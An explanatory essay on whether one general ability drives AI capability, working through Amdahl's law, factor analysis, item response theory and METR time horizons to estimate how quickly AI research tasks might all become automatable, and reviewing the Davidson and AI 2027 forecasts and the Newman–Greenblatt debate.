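# Does one general ability drive AI capability, and would AI research tasks then be automated together?

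## What it means for one variable to explain AI performance

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and choose which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves writing code and gathering data. They run the experiments while watching for failures, and they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI systems already do some of this work. Nobody knows whether they will become able to do the rest piece by piece over many years or nearly all of it at once.

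Some researchers expect AI research tasks to be automated at around the same time. Scores on very different AI tests tend to rise and fall together, and these researchers infer that one underlying variable determines success across tasks, perhaps a general ability or the length of task that an AI can finish reliably. If so, an AI that can write research code might also be close to being able to choose good experiments. The inference depends on what it means for one variable to "explain" many scores, and people use "explain" to make quite different claims.

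### Why the timing matters

The timing matters because of an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about faster computers. When only part of a job gets faster, the untouched part limits the gain:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

In this formula, a is the share of the original working time that goes to the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project lasts 100 days, 50 of which go to tasks that an AI can do. If the AI does them almost instantly, s is very large, a/s is close to zero, and about 50 days of work remain, so the project runs about twice as fast. If the AI can do 90 of the 100 days' work almost instantly, about 10 days remain and the speedup is about 10. If it does those 90 days of work only 10 times faster, 10 + 9 = 19 days remain, and the speedup is about 5.

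Most of the gain therefore comes at the end. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year for ten years, and does each tenth almost instantly. Research runs at twice its old speed after five years, five times after eight and ten times after nine. In the tenth year AI takes over the last of the work, and the speedup jumps to s. If all the tasks became automatable within one year, the whole speedup would happen in that year.

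In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worry about an abrupt rise like this, in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. They list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could prevent it, but add that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Some of the remaining days may not be human labour. For example, a three-month training run belongs to the (1 − a) part however good the AI is at everything else.

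Amdahl's formula assumes that the project stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work, treating the novel part of a task as the part that isn't sped up. It also cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people with more computing power may take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory where programming took very little time or effort might run far more experiments per idea. The speedups of 2 and 10 are for the old mix of work, and a different mix could be worth more.

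### Scores that move together

Suppose a tester gives five AI models three tests, each with a top mark of 100, and gets these invented scores:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Chart reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 80 |

Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line. To calculate the correlation between coding and mathematics, we multiply each model's difference from the average coding score by its difference from the average mathematics score. The averages are 50 and 40, and model A is 30 points below both, so its product is (−30) × (−30) = 900. The products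 for all the models add up to 2,500. Dividing this by about 2,683, the largest total possible for scores with this much spread, gives a correlation of 0.93. Coding and chart reading also correlate at 0.93 in this table, and mathematics and chart reading at 0.76.

A correlation between two tests doesn't measure how hard either one is. Subtracting ten points from every mathematics score would leave the correlation between mathematics and coding at 0.93. Two research tasks could therefore correlate perfectly across models and still become automatable years apart, if one is much harder than the other.

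A latent variable, or factor, is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer because it would explain why scores move together. In a one-factor model, an AI model's score on a test is the test's average score, plus the AI model's level of the factor times the test's weight, plus a residual, which is the part the other terms don't explain. A factor is general if scores on every test rise with it. The idea comes from the study of human intelligence, where Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

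The first principal component is only a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation among the models as possible. For the invented table, the weights are roughly 0.69 for coding, 0.59 for mathematics and 0.43 for chart reading, each applied to a score's distance from that test's average. The resulting values are −42 for Model A, −28 for B, −6 for C, +19 for D and +58 for E. These five numbers capture 93% of the variation in the table.

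A's component score of −42 predicts a chart-reading score of about 32, but A scored 40, so its residual on that test is +8. A tester who looked only at the component would miss A's relative strength in chart reading.

The calculation returns a first principal component for any table, even one with three unrelated tests. If those tests have equal spreads and no correlation, the component still captures about a third of the variation. So the existence of a first component is no evidence of a general factor, though the size of its share can be. That share depends on which tests the tester chose and whether she rescaled them to have equal spread.

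### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Averages have another weakness. A score of 30% may come from a weak model or a hard test, and the score alone cannot separate the two. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks jointly, from the record of successes and failures. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

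p = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. An AI whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. Two units below, it succeeds 12% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

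*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends the method for AI tests because it separates the difficulty of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from the capability of the model and puts both on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks, with an extra slope for each one. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests.

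The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one.

They also acknowledge that a single number does not cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they use one for simplicity. The same caveat applies to any chart that shows "capability" as one line, because fitting a one-ability formula gives one ability per model whether or not the models have only one. Jo and Wilson (2025) explain in *Position* that the general form of the theory allows several abilities at once. They also raise a problem with applying a theory built for people to AI. The theory treats unexplained errors as random, but an AI's errors often depend systematically on how the question is phrased or how the tester has set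 up the model.

A common scale makes it possible to define the quantities that matter for research automation:

- A task's threshold is the level of ability at which an AI does the task well enough to replace the person who did it. This can lie well above the task's difficulty in the Rasch sense, which marks even odds. If replacing a person takes 95% reliability, the threshold is about three units higher.
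- The difficulty spread of a set of tasks is the distance on the ability scale between the lowest threshold and the highest.
- The automation window is the time between the first and the last research task becoming automatable.

### Task length as the scale

An ability of 2.6 means little to anyone outside the field. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses hours instead. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit it with this formula:

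p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here h is the AI's 50% horizon, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β is a slope estimated separately for each AI. The formula is an item response theory model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty.

If an AI has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and β = 1 with natural logarithms, its chance of success on a task that takes a person 1 hour is σ(log 4 − log 1) = σ(1.386) = 80%. Its chance is 50% on a 4-hour task, by definition, and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

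Plotting these chances against task length gives the AI's success curve. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 2, the same AI would still have a 50% horizon of 4 hours, but it would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks and only 6% of sixteen-hour ones. Two AIs with the same horizon can therefore have very different reliability on short tasks.

The doubling time is how long the best horizon takes to double. If the leading AI's horizon went from 2 hours to 4 hours in six months, the doubling time over that period was six months. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling is an equal step, whether from one minute to two minutes or from one month to two months.

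A time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) points out that it is not how long the AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR estimates the human time for a task by taking the geometric mean of successful attempts, so if two people needed 1 hour and 4 hours, the estimate is 2 hours. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these estimates probably overstate how long an expert would need, since the people METR times know less about the task's background than a professional who does the same work every day.

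Kwa and colleagues differ from item response theory mainly in how they measure difficulty. They use the time a task takes humans, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty from the test-takers' own successes and failures. Using human time gives them a unit that people understand, and each AI's horizon no longer depends on which other AIs took the tests. But they have to assume that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. The formula gives an AI the same chance of success on every one-hour task, whether it is a routine data conversion or fixing a subtle bug, and any real difference between the two ends up in the residual.

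### A summary or a cause

None of these techniques shows whether the single variable causes the scores or only summarizes them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two examples. Readings from a set of mediocre thermometers in many different places will correlate, and factor analysis will yield one factor, temperature, which is real and causes each reading. An economic index also combines many figures into one, but it changes because they do and causes none of them.

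A principal component is always like an economic index. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, calls it a "conveniently weighted sumscore" and criticises personality researchers who treat their components as forces inside people. Suppose the developer of model C in the invented table trains it only on programming, and its coding score rises from 50 to 60 while its other scores stay the same. Using the same weights, C's component rises by about 7. If the component behaved like temperature, that rise would have raised C's mathematics score by about 4 points and its chart-reading score by about 3, but neither score changed.

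A factor model at least proposes a testable cause, but a good fit does not rule out rival explanations. Van der Maas and colleagues describe two. In the sampling model, the mind has many separate basic processes, and any two tests draw on some of the same ones, so the scores correlate without any general ability. In the mutualism model, separate abilities help each other grow, as language and thinking do. They report that a simple version of mutualism, in which every ability helps every other equally, implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor that affects all tests equally. Collecting more scores of the same kind could not show which model is right.

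*Toward a causal interpretation of the common factor model* (2017) argues for reading the factor as a cause of the scores, not merely a description of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, also allow a causal reading, but only with the restriction that the factor may cause differences between individuals without operating inside any one of them. In AI, a general factor might likewise explain why model E beats model B on every test, without this meaning that whatever improves E's coding will also improve its judgement.

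Forecasting research automation means predicting how models that don't exist yet will perform on tasks that haven't been tested. If the single variable is a cause of performance, and choosing good experiments depends on it, a measured rise in the variable is a reason to expect better choices of experiments. If it is only an index that summarizes performance, the same rise may reflect only better coding, and the forecast holds only while developers keep improving every ability together.

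## From one ability to a short automation window: the argument and its premises

The step from test scores that move together to research tasks that become automatable together needs four premises:

1. One variable predicts an AI's success across the tasks that make up AI research.
2. That variable will go on predicting success on tasks that no AI can do yet.
3. The thresholds of the research tasks lie close together on the variable.
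4. The variable grows fast compared with the distance between those thresholds.

If all four premises are true, the leading AI passes the lowest and highest thresholds within a short time of each other. Correlations between scores mainly support the claim that a shared variable exists. They don't measure difficulty, so they can't show how far apart the thresholds are, and they don't show how fast the best AI is improving.

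### Why a shared variable settles only the order

Suppose research consists of writing code, analysing results and choosing experiments, and AI can do each task once one ability reaches that task's threshold. If the best AI's ability rises by 2 units a year and the thresholds are 10, 11 and 12, AI takes over coding first and choosing experiments one year later. If the thresholds are 10, 20 and 40, the gap is 15 years. In both cases, any AI that can choose experiments can also write code, and a tester could find an equally strong general factor. A tester who knows that one ability governs the tasks can therefore predict which one AI will take over next, but not whether that will happen next month or in ten years.

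To get a time, she has to divide:

window = (highest threshold − lowest threshold) / growth in ability per year

The ability scale has no natural unit, so "close together" only makes sense relative to how fast ability grows. A spread of 2 units takes one year to cross at 2 units a year and twenty years at 0.1 units a year.

### Tasks that no AI has done yet

The window ends when AI can do the last research task, which every current AI probably fails at. Test scores tell us very little about such a task. If every model scores zero on it, the scores don't vary, so their correlation with scores on other tasks is undefined. Item response theory doesn't help much. The task's difficulty is probably well above the best AI's ability, but the fit keeps improving as the estimated difficulty rises, so the scores don't set an upper limit on it.

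Using task length avoids this problem because it measures difficulty independently of the test results. If difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs, a forecaster can place a month-long task on the scale before any AI has attempted it. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from AI successes and failures on several benchmarks, compares the estimates with human completion times, and reports this linear relationship. From this, it forecasts that the 50% horizon will double about every six months.

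The line relating task difficulty to human time may not be straight everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In their fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason in principle why the linear trend should continue for longer tasks.

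No task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026), and METR treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. A month of work is about 167 hours, more than five times as long as the longest task. Estimating when AI will manage month-long research tasks therefore means extending the trend well past the data.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) gives a reason to expect the pattern to weaken. It argues that AI improved across the board between 2019 and 2023 because developers trained it on broad internet data. It says they now rely more on carefully chosen data and practice environments, and that the remaining capabilities are "more specialized and unrelated to each other". If so, a variable that summarised past progress well could be poor at predicting progress on the remaining tasks. However, the essay offers no measurements, and its author expects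 training in practice environments to generalise somewhat further in future.

### The window formula

Suppose that task length does predict success, including on longer tasks, and that the horizon doubles every D months. If the horizon is h₀ today, then after T months it is

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/D)

The AI has even odds on a task of length t once h(T) equals t. Solving for T gives T = D × log₂(t/h₀), where log₂ counts how many doublings it takes to get from one number to another. Subtracting the date for the shortest task from the date for the longest makes h₀ cancel:

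window = doubling time × log₂(longest threshold / shortest threshold)

Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically useful projects take about an hour. They also forecast when AI will reach tasks of one work-month (167 hours), partly because new employees begin to produce value after roughly that long. Their work suggests end points of 1 hour and 167 hours, which are 7.4 doublings apart.

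The table below also shows a narrower range that starts at 40 hours, or one working week. The shortest doubling time in the table, 89 days, is the one METR (2026) reports for the period since 2024 in its Time Horizon 1.1 update. The longest, seven months, is Kwa and colleagues' estimate for 2019 to 2025. Four months is a round figure between the two.

| Thresholds | Doublings | Window at 89 days | Window at 4 months | Window at 7 months |
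|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 167 hours | 7.4 | 21.6 months | 29.5 months | 51.7 months |
| 40 to 167 hours | 2.1 | 6.0 months | 8.2 months | 14.4 months |

The choice of thresholds affects the window more than the doubling time does here. Raising the lower threshold from 1 hour to 40 hours makes the window 3.6 times shorter, while switching from the slowest doubling time to the fastest makes it 2.4 times shorter. A lower threshold of one minute would mean 13.3 doublings, or 53 months at a four-month doubling time. A forecast of a "two-year window" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster names the tasks at both ends.

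Since h₀ cancels, the AI's current level affects when the window opens but not how long it lasts. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's o1, which had a 39-minute horizon. At a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later and the window would also last longer.

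Errors in the human times cancel in the same way, but only if they are the same size for every task. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on the same problems. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes. By the maintainers' times, the two problems are two doublings apart, which is 8 months at a four-month doubling time. By the contractors' times, they are half a doubling apart, or 2 months. Two problems are only an illustration, but they show why research task times from a laboratory's own staff can't go straight into the formula, since METR's horizons are mostly based on times from people with less background knowledge of the task.

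The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 7.4 doublings take about 22 months instead of 29.5. If each takes 10% longer, they take about 41 months. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow the trend and AI that automates research to speed it up. They think substantial automation of AI research is likely once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon.

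### Why reliability delays automation without stretching it

So far a task has counted as automatable once the AI has even odds of success, but few laboratories would replace a researcher on those terms. METR's formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the success curve. At p = 80%, the bracket equals one quarter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. An AI then needs a 50% horizon of 5 hours to succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, and 835 hours to do the same for month-long tasks (167 working hours).

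Both thresholds are five times higher, so both dates come log₂ 5 = 2.3 doublings later, or about 9 months at a four-month doubling time. The ratio between the thresholds is still 167, so the window is still 7.4 doublings. Requiring 90% reliability on every task would delay each one by 3.7 doublings, and requiring 99% would delay each by 7.7. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, since Kwa and colleagues say their dataset is too small to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

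A different success curve leads to the same conclusion. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled an AI that has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Halving the failure rate then doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. At a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, the 90% horizon about two years after and the 99% horizon about four. These delays are the same for a one-hour task and a month-long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later view that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. That would change the delays, but each would still be the same for every task as long as the shape of the curve stayed fixed.

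The curve's shape has changed little so far. Kwa and colleagues measured doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon. The talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* treats this match as a puzzle, because 80% success might seem much harder to reach. METR also found that fitting one slope to all AIs predicted results on held-out tasks better than fitting a separate slope to each. If later AIs had steeper curves, the window would shrink. For example, if β were 0.86 when AI reached 80% on hour-long tasks and 2 when it reached 80% on month-long ones, the delays would be 2.3 doublings and 1 doubling, and the window would fall from 29.5 months to about 24.

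Reliability does change the window when tasks need different amounts of it. Suppose two tasks each take a person eight hours. The first is drafting an analysis that a colleague will check anyway, so a 50% success rate is enough. The second is setting up a training run that will occupy a laboratory's computers for weeks, so it needs 99%. With the same slope, the first becomes automatable when the 50% horizon reaches 8 hours, and the second when it reaches about 1,660 hours, or roughly ten work-months. At a four-month doubling time, that is a gap of 31 months.

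The direction of the effect depends on which tasks need the most reliability. If one-hour tasks need 50% reliability and month-long tasks need 99%, the gaps in length and reliability add up to 15 doublings, or five years. If one-hour tasks need 99% and month-long tasks need only 50%, the one-hour tasks become automatable about a month after the month-long ones.

The same formula describes how an AI gets better at tasks of a given length. To go from 20% success to 80%, its horizon must grow from one fifth of the required horizon to five times it. That 25-fold increase is 4.6 doublings, which take about 19 months at a four-month doubling time. For a single task, this would be a long period in which the AI sometimes succeeds, but not reliably.

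But the success curve is an average over many tasks, and success on individual tasks may change more abruptly. METR runs each AI several times on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the standard curve were right and the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would either all succeed or all fail. The actual figure is 83%. Zhao similarly notes that a curve of success against length mixes how an AI behaves within one task with how tasks differ from each other.

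In the extreme case, AI goes from always failing a task to always succeeding at it. A 20% success rate on week-long tasks would then mean that the AI can reliably do one in five of them, and requiring 80% success on each task would cause almost no delay. However, there would be 4.6 doublings between the AI mastering a fifth of the week-long tasks and mastering four fifths, so tasks of equal length would have a long automation window of their own. Part of the difference between tasks of equal length is error in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Any difference that remains after correcting for this error would make the real window longer than the formula gives.

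### Four cases

The table shows how much depends on there being a single factor, with dates in months from today. All cases assume that the leading AI has a one-hour horizon today on every kind of work, that a 50% success rate is enough, and that horizons double every four months unless stated otherwise. In the two-factor cases, one ability governs engineering tasks and a separate one governs judgement tasks, such as choosing experiments. Thresholds for both kinds of task range from 40 to 167 hours.

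| Case | First task | Last task | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, thresholds from 1 to 167 hours | 0 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| One factor, thresholds from 40 to 167 hours | 21.3 | 29.5 | 8.2 |
| Two factors growing at equal speed | 21.3 | 29.5 | 8.2 |
| Two factors, with judgement growing at half speed | 21.3 | 59.1 | 37.8 |

A single factor is neither sufficient nor necessary for a short window. One factor with a wide spread gives a window of almost two and a half years, while two separate factors that grow equally fast give exactly the same dates as one factor with a narrow spread. Even if training that improved engineering did nothing for judgement, the window would still be 8.2 months as long as developers improved both at the same rate. If judgement started one doubling behind, each judgement task would become automatable four months later and the window would be 12.2 months.

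A factor that improves at half speed has a much larger effect because the lag grows with every doubling. If the judgement horizon doubles every eight months, AI can do the last judgement task after 59.1 months instead of 29.5. AI can do all the engineering after 29.5 months, but it can't do any of the judgement tasks until month 42.6. If judgement is a tenth of the original work, Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to about 10 times for the 13 months in between, however fast the engineering gets.

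A single factor would rule out this kind of lag if it also governed the tasks that AI can't do yet, because there would be no separate ability to fall behind. Evidence for a single factor wouldn't show how far apart the tasks' difficulty thresholds are, so that needs separate evidence.

Kwa and colleagues found examples of both equal and unequal speeds. Using models from 2024, they found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They suspect that some of this roughly twofold gap comes from time estimates that were too short for the easiest software problems. They also rated tasks for "messiness", which includes unclear scoring and the need to look for missing information. AIs did worse on messier tasks, but between January 2023 and May 2025 success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both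 the messier and the cleaner group. This looks more like a constant delay on messier tasks than progress at half the speed. However, none of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and they put writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

Judgement may lag behind other research skills because it is harder to train. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* points out that developers can easily generate practice examples and clear rewards for writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. By contrast, it often takes a long time to learn whether a research idea was good, and there are few results to learn from. But a laboratory held back by judgement would have a strong incentive to move staff and computing power to improving it, so even if judgement improves at half speed today, it might speed up later.

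## Forecasting models that place research tasks on one scale

Forecasting with a single variable means choosing a scale, estimating how far apart the research tasks lie on it, and estimating how fast AI moves along it. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, used the amount of computing used to train an AI as its scale. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, started from the length of coding tasks.

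### Effective compute

Training an AI takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer of them, so Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts both together:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" is how efficiently algorithms use each operation, relative to 2020 algorithms. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth as many operations, each operation in a 2025 training run counts as ten. Davidson assumes that some amount of effective compute would be enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and that AI can do a growing share of tasks as the largest training run approaches that amount. This puts research tasks on the same scale as all other cognitive work in the economy.

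The line measures the effective compute that goes into an AI, so Davidson's model doesn't need a general ability like the one that factor analysts look for. Full automation could come from many narrow AIs working together, and he thinks his model describes that case better than it describes a single capable AI. Coding and judgement could be separate skills and still lie on the line if both improve as effective compute grows.

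His window opens when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and closes when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the change would be profitable and that organisations could make it within a year. Davidson's best guess was that closing the window takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as opening it, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He put the estimate together from several rough comparisons:

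- **Total requirement.** His median guess was that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He thought 10²⁷ would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks, so the gap had to be less than nine orders of magnitude.
- **Language models.** OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might cross the gap, and 300 × 300 is about five orders of magnitude.
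- **Brains.** A 10% bigger human brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extended a very long way, this gives a brain ten times bigger about 120 extra points, which he thought would be enough. An AI might need 10 to 100 times more training compute for the same gain, so the gap would be one or two orders of magnitude.
- **Length of training tasks.** If AI could learn 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds, but the rest only from examples that take months, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude.
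- **Reorganising work.** Handing a fifth of a job to a machine usually means rearranging the rest. An AI that can slot in without this may be almost as hard to build as one that can do the whole job, which suggests a smaller gap.

None of these comparisons involves a research task. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that most of the evidence for a small gap treats intelligence as one-dimensional. An AI that is very strong at some tasks and weak at others might automate 20% of work long before the rest. He notes that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that were never going to automate all of them.

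Davidson first estimated how long crossing the gap would take with human investment alone. Effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A more detailed simulation with further bottlenecks gave 12 years, and this fell to five when he let AI speed up research and the economy. Across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median time was 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for software and hardware research.

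His own probabilities also allowed for things that the simulations left out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. They assume that full automation arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Whole economy | AI R&D alone |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The window for AI research is longer because Davidson expects AI to automate research before most other work. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it is already doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own improvement. The research window starts earlier, when AI is contributing less to that improvement. Both columns leave out the time AI takes to go from its first task to 20% of them.

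Davidson assumes the first two of the four premises, that one variable predicts success across research tasks and that it will keep doing so for tasks no AI can currently do. He uses the gap to estimate the distance between thresholds and the simulation to estimate the speed of growth. The distance estimate is the weaker of the two. It ranges from one to eight orders of magnitude, which would mean a window of 2 to 16 years at a growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

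### The milestones in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

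The forecasts behind the scenario use a series of milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which can do all the engineering in AI research. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any person at AI research, and the last is an AI that is superintelligent at everything.

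The forecasters dated the superhuman coder in two ways. They extended METR's time-horizon trend. Separately, they extended scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems, and added time for the gaps between solving test problems and doing the job. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI's help or extra computing power. Going from the coder to the researcher would take about four years, with a 15% chance of taking no extra time.

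They then divided the human time by the speedup from AI. They estimated this speedup at 5 times once the superhuman coder existed, 25 times for the researcher and 250 times for the superintelligent researcher, relying partly on small surveys of people at AI companies. At a constant speedup of 5, four years of human work takes under ten months, or less if the speedup grows during that work. In total, the forecast fits more than a century of human research into a few years.

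This method needs a single variable only up to the coder milestone. The forecasters estimate each later step separately, so research judgement can lag behind coding by as much as they think likely. But no trend connects the later steps to anything testers have measured, so the forecasters rely on their own judgement for both the distance between milestones and the speedups.

### Newman's objection from Amdahl's law

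Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued in 2025 that the whole forecast depended on research escaping Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall speedup. Speeding up research hundreds or thousands of times requires AI to accelerate almost every part of it, and he thought research had far more parts than the forecasters modelled. People also clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and bring in experts from other fields.

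Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no better at the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. If all 200 activities were the same size, the ten would be 5% of the work and the limit would be 20 times.

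The *AI 2027* forecasters had anticipated a simpler version of the objection. They argued that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research without speeding up the experiments themselves, because each experiment would be worth more. Newman replied that progress isn't just the product of two factors, and that good judgement about experiments would probably come well after the ability to carry them out.

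Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that Newman had misread the milestones, because each one depends on the AI's weakest important skill. An AI that is hopeless at ten necessary activities isn't yet a superhuman AI researcher, however good it is at the other 190. He added that the AI in the scenario works about 30 times faster than a person. Even if it were only as skilled as people at the ten slowest activities, it would do them 30 times faster, which would raise Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt thought that a shortage of computing power for experiments was a more serious limit.

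Lifland expected progress to be less uneven than Newman did. He thought the key skill was research taste, the judgement to pick promising experiments and interpret their results well, and that it was fairly general. He also thought coding projects lasting months would be nearly as vague and hard to check as other research, so AI wouldn't master them much earlier.

Newman conceded that he had read "AI researcher" too narrowly, as the work of people with that job title, and he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit the speedup after each milestone. But he thought the milestones might take longer to reach under the broader definitions. He still doubted that AI would progress quickly on messy tasks without clear rewards, or that research could go hundreds of times faster with roughly the same computing power and data. He also wanted someone to list everything that goes into building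 a new model, which neither side had done.

Greenblatt's reply defends the speedups after a milestone, but it makes the milestone's date depend on the hardest task. If AI masters 190 activities by 2027 and the last ten in 2031, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2031. Until then, the remaining activities limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. A trend in typical test scores might predict the 2027 date well but be little help in predicting the 2031 date. A wide spread in difficulty would therefore hurt the forecast as Newman feared, but before the milestone rather than after it.

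Progress has been slower than in the scenario, at least until late 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that their quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the year from automated coding to superintelligence would become about a year and a half. Newman later noted on the blog Second Thoughts that, by the forecasters' own estimate, the speedup AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to schedule. The forecasters say part of that shortfall comes from lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. One of the scenario's authors replied to Newman that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

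### How long a task must an automated coder finish?

The AI Futures Project's next model, released at the end of 2025, went back to effective compute as the scale. Davidson had placed tasks on that scale by guessing the training requirement for full automation and working backwards. The AI Futures forecasters instead use current trends to locate one milestone, the automated coder, and model research taste separately. They leave out AI's effect on chip design, which Davidson included.

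The automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the forecasters predicted its arrival by choosing the time horizon an AI would need to qualify. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one, at 80% reliability. The forecasters also shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

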